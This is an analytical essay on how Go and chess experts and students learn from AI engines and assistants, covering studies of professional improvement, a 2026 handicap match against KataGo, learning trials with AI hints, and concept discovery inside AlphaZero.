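- They looked at replies to an unexpected move. Suppose Black takes one corner and White takes another, both as KataGo would, and Black then plays something KataGo wouldn't. White's reply can't come from a memorised series of KataGo's best moves, yet such replies also improved.

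They also tested the rise in novelty. It remained when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The trend hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived. If players had been copying whole sequences from engine games, many of their supposedly novel moves would have had a precedent in the expanded database.

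According to tuesdaybornwhale, these tests check for a kind of memorisation that Go players don't use. Chess players can memorise whole positions because the board is small and every piece matters to the next move. Go players memorise local patterns, mostly in the corners, which barely affect each other early in the game. By move 7 of one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the sequence matched none in a database of 80,000 games. But up to move 36, both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

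Two players could easily produce a sequence that nobody has recorded while playing every move from memory. A player who knows 20 patterns for each of the four corners can combine them in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways, and in many more if the players switch between corners before finishing a pattern. The study covers only roughly 100,000 games. Adding engine games to the database wouldn't reveal that the moves were memorized, because 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves.

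The objection also affects the other tests. Early in the game, engines often rate more than ten moves almost equally, and professionals know many of them. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be a memorised second choice, and a reply to an "unexpected" move may be one the player learned years ago. *The dual edges of AI* reported that corner play narrowed after 2017, which fits with players memorising moves.

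The tests make it unlikely that professionals were reciting whole games from engines, but they don't rule out that players were combining memorised patterns. Combining them takes some judgement, because a player has to decide which pattern suits the rest of the board and when to leave one unfinished. Tuesdaybornwhale thinks players use little of this judgement before move 60, and counts only five to ten real decisions up to that point in a typical tournament game.

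The rest of the game offers better evidence, because positions become too complex to memorise. Shin, Kim and Kim found that Korean players improved up to about their 50th move, but not from there to their 140th. The researchers counted each player's moves separately, so the improvement lasted until about move 100 in games that averaged 216 moves, not until move 60, as Tuesdaybornwhale says. If memorised patterns run out near move 60, they can't easily explain the better play between moves 60 and 100. However, the evidence for those moves comes only from Korean players, and the larger study stops before them.

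tuesdaybornwhale argues that the lack of improvement later in the game matters most, because the first 60 moves almost never decide a professional game. In this view, players have learned which opening moves engines rate highly, but not well enough to play better when the game becomes difficult.

The studies may miss some improvement late in the game, though, because of how they measure quality. Win rate is most sensitive to mistakes when the game is close. A one-point mistake can then lower it by 10 to 20 percentage points, while a player who is already down to 10% can't lose 15 more. Games tend to become one-sided towards the end, so a professional could save several points of territory there and barely change the win rate. Tuesdaybornwhale uses this fact to argue that the index exaggerates early mistakes, but the same fact makes the index bad at detecting progress in the endgame. Measuring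 lost points with KataGo's score estimates would test the later moves more fairly.

### An engine as the judge of its own students

Professionals train with engines that learned from self-play, such as KataGo. If these engines overrate the same moves, players who adopt those moves will get higher scores from KataGo even though they play slightly worse. This risk is greater when the improvement is small, and here it is 0.6 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.04 points of territory per move.

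The usual defence of the index is that engines are so much stronger than people that agreement with them is good evidence of quality. Beheim notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Even tuesdaybornwhale accepts that the index more or less measures what it should. The researchers checked that it separates people from engines, and experts who play honestly from experts who cheat. These checks don't remove the circularity completely, since a cheater also gets a high score by agreeing with an engine. But cheaters win more, and a shared mistake would have to be common and systematic to produce the whole rise.

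Results between professionals can't show whether they make better decisions on their own, because nobody's rating changes if everyone improves equally. A game against an engine is a separate check, since the rules determine who wins regardless of how the engine evaluates the moves.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two black stones before White's first move. KataGo also received only half a point of komi. Together these gave him a lead worth about 18.5 points. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose two stones because he thought he could not win an even game and would be the favourite with three.

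The other conditions also favoured him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds for each move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in an interview that KataGo's mode for handicap games also seems to have been off. In that mode, the engine assumes it can search further than its opponent, so it sets more traps.

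Shin Jin-seo lost the first game. KataGo placed an early stone unusually far from his corner stone. Shin said afterwards that the move might have been a one-point mistake but had made a month of preparation useless. He fell behind in a fight and resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points down.

He won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a long, difficult corner sequence for more than 50 moves without an error. The sequence filled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had planned to avoid fighting, but in the middle of the game he cut a large group of white stones in two and won the fight that followed.

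He won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95%. He lost only seven points of his initial lead and, according to Morse, gave up some of these deliberately to keep the position simple.

The games illustrate both sides of the dispute over memorisation. In the first game, one odd move took Shin Jin-seo out of his preparation, and he never recovered. In the second, he played a long engine sequence from memory and then won a fight that he couldn't have prepared. KataGo varied its opening again in the third game, and this time he coped well.

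Morse gives a rough figure for comparison. FineArt, another strong Go engine, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who have two stones, though those games allow only a minute per move. If Shin Jin-seo's chance of winning each game is $p$, and the games are independent, his chance of winning at least two of three is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The chance of winning at least two of three games is 2.8% if $p$ is 10%, 22% if $p$ is 30%, and 50% if $p$ is 50%. He probably has a better chance under these conditions than an average professional has against FineArt. The result is otherwise weak evidence of his true strength, because a 95% confidence interval for two wins in three games runs from about 9% to 99%. Before the match, some analysts had suggested that a top professional might need six stones. After these three games, that looks far too pessimistic.

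After his win, Shin Jin-seo said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. He didn't compare the match with Lee Sedol's single win in an even game. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice, even with this handicap.

The match is even weaker evidence on whether professionals have improved since 2016, because nobody played KataGo at two stones before engines were available. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, believes that without ten years of learning from AI even three stones would have been difficult, but no such match took place. Shin Jin-seo is also far from typical. Morse considers him the strongest player in history by a wide margin, and Shin had spent months preparing for this opponent.

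The measured improvement is small compared with the handicap. By the conversion above, professionals gained a little over one point in the opening, and the best of them still needed a lead of 18.5 points to win two games out of three. According to Morse, the sponsors want to hold the match every year, perhaps with KataGo's handicap mode switched on. A yearly match could show whether top professionals are still improving, but only if they face the same version of KataGo with the same settings each time.

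## How experts train with a stronger machine

Go professionals used to study with books, old game records and each other. A strong engine gives them an opponent that is always available, an immediate score for every move, and examples of how play might continue. But it doesn't give reasons or make the kinds of mistakes people make.

### What a learner gets from the machine

A player who wants to practise against a stronger person has to find one with free time, and that person gains little from the game. A program can play at any hour, for as long as the player wants. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) quotes Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who grew up in Russia without such programs. He lists advantages that later players had and he didn't, including strong sparring partners, huge opening references and perfect play in some endgames.

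Engines also changed how players review their games. Go professionals used to replay a game together and discuss which moves were errors. Shin Jin-seo, quoted in Choi and colleagues' study of 749,190 professional moves, says engines have made these discussions almost meaningless. He now looks at the win rate, and counts a move as an error if it lowers the rate from 60% to 40% and as a critical mistake if it lowers it from 80% to 20%.

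A Go engine typically suggests three to five moves, with a win rate for each and the five to ten moves likely to follow. A player who prefers a different move can try it on the screen and see the best reply. Shin Jin-seo also uses an engine to predict what his opponents will play early in the game.

A Go player who trains with an engine has to work out for himself what he misjudged, whereas a human teacher might tell him that his group was weaker than it looked. Engines also don't make mistakes from fatigue, so someone who trains only with them gets little practice at punishing a tired opponent's blunder.

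### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had to wait until about 1989, because Soviet industry made no competing product and a Western trade embargo made it almost impossible to import microchips. Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay as a natural experiment. They followed about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union between 1970 and 2000, through more than 500,000 games. For the years after 1977, their comparison in its simplest form is

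$$\text{effect} = (\text{West}_{\text{after}} - \text{West}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Soviet}_{\text{after}} - \text{Soviet}_{\text{before}})$$

Any improvement that both regions shared, such as better opening theory, cancels out. The full analysis also adjusts for each player's age and usual strength.

Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score in an even match to 51.6%. Ratings in the West and the Soviet Union had followed similar paths before 1977. They moved apart while only the West had computers, then returned to a common trend. But the Soviet Union was collapsing in the later years, which must have affected its players in other ways too.

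The estimate covers everyone who could have bought a computer, whether or not they did, and nobody recorded how many tournament players used one. If half the Western players trained with a computer and the rest gained nothing, the average gain among users would be 22 points.

There is stronger evidence that chess computers helped players than of how much they helped, and two other measures add to the uncertainty. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, more than 11 Elo points can explain. The quality of individual moves, measured with Stockfish, clearly improved only when players had the white pieces. Training with computers may explain this, since early models always opened the same way as White, so people usually took White themselves. But the difference between the two colours was not statistically significant.

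The gains went mainly to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale that year. Early models played like amateurs and later ones like grandmasters, so stronger players began to benefit as the machines improved. When the researchers treated the machines as 250 or 500 Elo points stronger than they were, this pattern became much weaker. The pattern is useful evidence because it comes from comparing players within the same region and year, where the political upheaval affected everyone.

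Players with fewer chances to practise against people also gained more. The benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries where the number of chess events per player was one standard deviation above the average. Players with access to a stronger computer entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they had previously entered some for practice. Between 1980 and 1988, the spread of ratings grew less in Western Europe than in the Soviet Union, which suggests that computers helped weaker players keep up.

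Gaessler and Piezunka then looked at games in which the opponent blundered. A blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers, but by only about 30 for players with access. The researchers conclude that people who trained with machines didn't learn to exploit human mistakes as well as other players did. The difference is small, and it may instead be because players with access already won more of the games in which nobody blundered, so a blunder had less room to raise their chance of winning. They still won more often than other players after a blunder.

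### Learning from an engine stronger than everyone

Many tournament players could once beat the chess computers they practiced against. Choi and colleagues measured what happened when Go professionals got engines stronger than any human player. They compared each of the first 30 moves in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019 with Leela Zero's choice.

Before the public release of Leela in February 2017, the average move lowered the win rate by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's top-ranked move. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The frequency of errors, which Choi and colleagues defined as moves that lowered the win rate by at least 10 points, fell by a third, and the largest mistake in a game shrank by about a fifth. Players also chose the engine's top-ranked move more often, which suggests that they had learned from engines.

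The improvement was concentrated early in the game. In the first 30 moves, younger professionals improved by 0.203 points more than older ones, but over the first 180 moves the extra improvement averaged only 0.050. If every game lasted that long, the extra improvement after move 30 would be

$$\frac{180 \times 0.050 - 30 \times 0.203}{150} \approx 0.02$$

This is about a tenth of the figure for the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have the most to learn where there are the most possible moves and the consequences are hardest to see. A simpler explanation is that openings recur, so players can soon reuse what they learn.

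"Younger" here means under 27 when Leela came out. The two age groups had followed the same trend until then, so the gap probably doesn't continue an older difference. Choi and colleagues attribute it to younger players' greater trust in algorithms and familiarity with new technology. They had no record of who used an engine or for how long, so they can't tell whether younger players studied with engines more or learned more from each hour. Older players used engines too, so the difference between the groups understates the total effect.

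An older professional could play better than in 2015 and still win less often if younger opponents learned more. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones before 2017 and 58.5% afterwards. The estimated increase is 2.4 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the players.

Access to engines seems to have mattered as well. Players from China and South Korea improved significantly more than players from Japan, where AlphaGo attracted little attention. On Google's index of search interest, AlphaGo scored 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. An expert told the researchers that people in Japan regard Go as an art form, which may have slowed adoption of engines. This comparison uses search interest as a stand-in for engine use, and the three countries also train their professionals differently.

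Professionals at every level benefited. The best tenth of players closed their gap to the engine by up to 45%, and the weakest fifth by up to 49%. This fits the earlier result from chess, where players gained mainly from machines stronger than themselves. A 2015 release of the much weaker Crazy Stone produced no measurable improvement among professionals. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that professionals needed a stronger teacher rather than more practice games. But the newer engines also gave much more information, so their strength may not have been the only reason players improved.

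Even a strong engine helps only if the player reviews the right games. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a large online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for computer feedback after a success than a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. Stronger players asked for feedback more often. Free access to the same engine may therefore help some players much more than others.

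### When learners can ask for the answer

A professional player normally sees the engine's evaluation after choosing a move in a real game, but someone practising with an AI assistant can often get the answer before attempting the problem. Several controlled trials have tested how having the answer available this early affects learning.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI. Both assistants used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023.

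During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students then worked alone, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had access to AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but its users' advantage in practice didn't carry over to their own work. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

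GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, so wrong answers may have caused part of the harm. A later trial largely avoided this problem by using chess, where engines are very reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had worked on the mathematics trial, and Stefanos Poulidis recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of training at home. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), all had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

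Everyone played on the same platform, against an engine that matched their level. The two groups differed in one feature:

- In the first group, an alert appeared when the position contained an important opportunity. It didn't reveal the move. After the student had played, the platform either confirmed that this was the best move or showed the better one and explained it.
- Students in the second group got the same alerts and feedback, but they also had a button that revealed the best move, with an explanation and a likely continuation.

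The group without the button improved by 64% and the group with it by 30%, according to the platform's own page, *Research platform overview*. The difference remained in tests some weeks after the training. The students with the button had done better in training games, where they could use it.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that these students also pressed the button more over time, from about 5 times per game in the first week to 11 by the last. They played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button reduced their sense of accomplishment. Less practice can explain only part of their smaller gain. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%, still far above the 30% they achieved.

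Most of the harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult for the student but within reach. Asking about very easy or impossibly hard positions made little difference. This makes sense if people learn by working out what they can almost do already. But students chose when to ask for help, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two groups.

Stronger players also relied on the button too much. It reduced learning less for students who had spent more hours on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than they would have without it. Students knew the risk, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* quotes one who told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what training they would prefer in future, 40% of the students who had the button chose a version with no tips,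 the most popular answer.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) offers an economic model that could explain this answer. If resisting a tempting option takes effort, the option can make someone worse off even if they never use it. Without that effort, an extra option normally does no harm, because people can ignore it. The model also allows AI to increase learning in some circumstances, so it doesn't imply that learners should avoid AI.

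Both groups in the chess trial improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. Those members weren't a randomly chosen control group and may have been less keen to improve. Still, the trial gives no reason to think the button made anyone worse at chess. Its users learned less than they could have, whereas the students who had used GPT Base did worse than students who had no AI.

Unrestricted help also reduced learning in shorter trials. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave some participants ChatGPT for tasks such as fraction problems, then took it away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, reports a later loss in performance of about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had used ChatGPT did worse than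 about 66% of those who hadn't. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Glessmer questions how much such a result shows about learning. The participants were paid the same however well they did, and the assistant disappeared without warning. They may simply have lost interest in doing fractions by hand. This objection applies less to the chess players, who had chosen the game, trained for months and could earn bonuses.

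It also doesn't easily explain lower scores on a test taken long after the help has ended. ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch* describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which half of 120 university students could use ChatGPT for an assignment. On a surprise test 45 days later, those students averaged 5.75 out of 10, and the others averaged 6.85. The effect also appears in people with professional experience. The review cites a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster.

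Research outside experiments has found similar results. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that followed students before and after they started using AI. Six months after starting, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The students self-reported when they had started, and early adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial.

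### An attempt before the answer

The learners who did well usually had to make their own choice before they saw the machine's. Go professionals had already chosen their moves in games they had played. The more successful chess students chose a move after an alert that didn't reveal the machine's choice. Learners using GPT Base or the chess button could skip this step, and their results improved only while they had the help.

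Both groups of chess students got explanations. The button gave one group a reason along with the move, while the other group got explanations only after moving. An explanation seems to help less when the learner hasn't yet struggled with the question it answers. Prompting people to explain their own reasoning also moderately improved learning in an analysis of 64 studies cited in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026).

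Poulidis and his colleagues place more weight on who controls the help. They recommend that the system decide when to give it, since learners ask too often. Their trial can't fully support this, because the groups differed in two ways. Students with the button could choose when to get help and could see the answer before they moved. Separating the two effects would require a third group whose platform sometimes showed the best move in advance without being asked.

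Other evidence suggests that easy access is part of the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Weaker puzzle solvers may have asked more, which would make the harm look larger than it was. Knowledge at Wharton suggests limiting the number of requests or making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, so they are more likely to try first.

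Withholding help can go too far, since a learner who is completely stuck may learn nothing. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma, as *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains. The chess trial suggests one compromise, which is to tell learners that a position deserves attention and let them find the move.

Professional players can get an engine's answer as easily as the chess students could, but they improved anyway. They may be more disciplined, but tournament rules also help them. Every official game requires them to make decisions for hours without an engine, however much they use one at home, and they can check each decision afterwards. The chess students with the button had no such requirement in their training games.

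## Whether people come to understand what the machine knows

In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge, and Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human choosing the move at one in 10,000. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says that players now think such a move is reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. This is evidence that players accepted the move, but they could have accepted it without knowing why it works.

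### Three tests

Each of the three parts of understanding, which are prediction, explanation and extension, can be tested:

- For prediction, the person names the machine's choice before seeing it.
- For explanation, the person says what makes the choice better than the alternatives, in a way that other people can check.
- For extension, the person faces a new case in which the same idea leads to a good choice.

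Suppose a chess player has memorised the first ten moves of an engine's usual opening. She can predict every move the engine would make as long as her opponent follows the same line. On move eight, her opponent plays a bad reply outside that line. The engine would now win a pawn, but she doesn't see how and plays her next memorised move. Her predictions were right only in positions she had already seen.

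If someone asks her to explain her seventh move, she might say that it controls the centre. This is true, but two other moves would have controlled the centre too, so it doesn't explain why the engine rejected them. Suppose the move's real advantage is that it keeps Black's knight off its best square, and the bad reply leaves that knight with no safe square at all. A player who knew this would have a good chance of finding the winning move. She doesn't know it, so she can't explain her move or punish the mistake.

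People can also pass one test and fail another. A grandmaster may find the right move by feel without being able to explain it, and a commentator may give a good explanation of a move he would never have found. Extension is easy to score, and it is the hardest of the three tests to fake because memory doesn't help much in a new position. For the same reason, researchers who looked for memorisation among Go professionals examined moves in positions that nobody had recorded.

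### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

An engine's moves and win rates don't include reasons, but researchers can look for reasons inside the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a human concept from this list:

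$$g(\mathbf{z}_d) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_d + b$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_d$ is the list of activations at layer $d$, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers fit to data. They first have to define the concept as a function of the board. The function for the bishop pair, for instance, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Without changing AlphaZero, they then choose $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make the probe match this function on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and test the probe on 30,000 others.

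McGrath and colleagues probed for 116 concepts of their own and for the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation. They also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network, to check whether a probe succeeded only because the concept was easy to read from the board itself. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network. Most of this improvement began after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Across the network's 20 main layers, it usually levelled off around the tenth.

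AlphaZero learned chess concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognize. It first learned the value of the pieces, settling on values close to the conventional ones. Piece mobility and king safety became important later. Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training without having seen these results. He thought that the version from step 16,000 misjudged material, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in judging king safety. Because his assessment matched the probe results, it is less likely that the probes had picked up meaningless patterns.

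Probing can't find a concept that no chess player has thought of, because someone must define the concept as a function before testing AlphaZero for it. Even if every probe succeeded, the results would show only that AlphaZero's knowledge includes much of what human players know.

There are signs that AlphaZero's knowledge includes more than familiar chess concepts. A probe for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate as AlphaZero trained, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without human labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. These could be new chess ideas, or familiar ideas in a form the method doesn't separate well.

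Finding a concept with a probe also doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers could read Stockfish's measure of material imbalance (the value of having particular combinations of pieces) from AlphaZero's early layers, but that measure had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

Predicting "the machine" is also difficult because AlphaZero's preferences varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening, Black has two main third moves that many experts consider equally good. Two runs gave one move a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave the other move a similar probability. Someone who had learned to predict one version would be wrong about another, without understanding chess any less. Failing to predict an engine's choice between nearly equal moves is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks understanding.

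### Searching for concepts that people lack

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) started from AlphaZero's own choices instead of a list of human concepts. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can learn and then use to solve an unseen task, which is close to the test of extension.

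They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, represented by a vector $\mathbf{v}$. Multiplying $\mathbf{v}$ by a position's activations then measures how strongly the concept is present. To find such a vector, they compare the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same search, and solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t} \ \text{ for every } t$$

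Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}$ are those after $t$ moves of the worse one. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf{v}$ pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The problem is convex, so a solution that is the best of those nearby is also the best overall.

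Suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) in the worse line, and after two moves they are (1, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 higher than the worse line after each move. The smallest vector that meets this requirement is (0, 0.5, 0), which gives no weight to the first and third activations. The preferred line then scores 2.5 and 2, and the worse line scores 0.5 and 1. The real layer that supplied many of the concepts has 16,384 activations.

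A plan can also work by preventing something, and then the inequality is reversed. To narrow down the possible vectors, the researchers added worse lines that branched off from the preferred line at later moves.

The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The knowledge that separates those versions is less likely to be elementary, because AlphaZero probably learned it late in training. The researchers also chose layers of the network where activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games. In the 19th layer, for example, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the two were almost equal in the raw input. This is indirect evidence that AlphaZero has ideas people lack, since an extra direction need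 not be a useful idea about chess.

### Filtering the candidates

Most of the vectors this produced were useless because they stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, they collected example positions, called prototypes, in which its vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

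Other students, who trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, learned more slowly, so the prototypes were better teaching material. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions. Part of what they learned must therefore have been useful in chess generally rather than specific to one concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next one tested novelty, by asking how well a concept vector could be rebuilt from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games:

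$$\text{novelty}(k) = E_{\text{human}}(k) - E_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

$E(k)$ is the error left after rebuilding the vector from $k$ directions. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Schut and colleagues call a concept "novel" if AlphaZero's games express it better than grandmasters' games do, based on how AlphaZero's network represents both. By this definition, some player may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts are often related to known ones, such as long-term sacrifices, and think the novelty may lie in how AlphaZero combines them and when it applies them.

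### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved a set of puzzles, made from prototypes, to establish a baseline.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. There was no explanation in words, and the concepts had no names.
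3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. The concepts were different for each player, and the puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
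|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.

One of the puzzles shows what they were supposed to learn. White has to decide where to put a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up where the grandmaster wanted it, but Black's pawn now stands on h6, where it leaves the king more exposed.

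That difference matters four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop in AlphaZero's main line. By the usual count, White has given 9 points for 6, but White can keep developing while Black's king remains weak. White is better with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to advance and sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster explained the move well after seeing AlphaZero's lines. He wrote that the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and supports the later advance, which he called "not natural". He had solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase, and he solved two of the four new ones.

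### What the grandmasters may have learned

The new puzzles test prediction in unfamiliar positions, and also extension if AlphaZero's move is the best one. Memorising the solutions from the second phase wouldn't have helped, so the design is better than asking players whether they found the examples instructive. But the results don't show that the players learned the particular concepts.

Schut and colleagues report that players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept on average, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The sample is tiny, however, and one player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved. The standard error also seems too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Given those counts and a total gain of 11, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32, which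 would put the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. If one counts only the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two happens by chance about 11% of the time.

A control group would matter even more than a larger sample. The researchers compared networks trained on a concept's prototypes with networks trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The players might have improved just by working out what kind of puzzle they faced. Suppose a grandmaster narrows a position down to three moves, one of which looks natural, and notices after a few solutions that AlphaZero rarely plays the natural move. If he now guesses between the other two, he will be right about half the time without having learned any concept.

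Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that world-class players already search for unusual moves, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That seems reasonable, but an experiment could settle it. One group would study solutions for the concept in the final test, and another would study equally surprising solutions for a different concept. If both groups improved by the same amount, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style or about the puzzles.

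The scoring may also have counted some good answers as wrong. AlphaZero tries to find the best move against perfect play. A grandmaster could understand that move and still choose another that sets problems for a tired opponent.

It is also hard to say what the players are supposed to have understood. The researchers say it is perhaps not immediately clear what the bishop move and the queen move have in common. They graphed how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing material, but they don't define it. So the grandmasters could explain individual moves, but nobody could fully explain the concept. The grandmasters may still have learned it, since people learn to recognise faces and musical styles from examples without being able to define them. But it would be difficult for a grandmaster to teach the idea to a student, except by showing the same positions.

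Players attempted the final puzzles after studying the solutions, and they knew that each position hid something. In a tournament game, nobody tells them which position calls for a strange bishop move. The study didn't measure whether they remembered the ideas months later or used them in their own games. An abstract on the website of Schut and colleagues' research group at Oxford fairly describes the human study as "preliminary" and a "proof of concept". The results make it plausible that top players can learn new ideas from a machine's examples.

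### Asking a language model to explain the engine

Most players would rather have the reason for a move in words. Language models such as ChatGPT write fluently about chess, but many play much worse than chess engines, so researchers have tried to combine the two. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a method that extracts concepts from a chess network, selects the most important ones for the position, and gives them to a language model, which writes the commentary.

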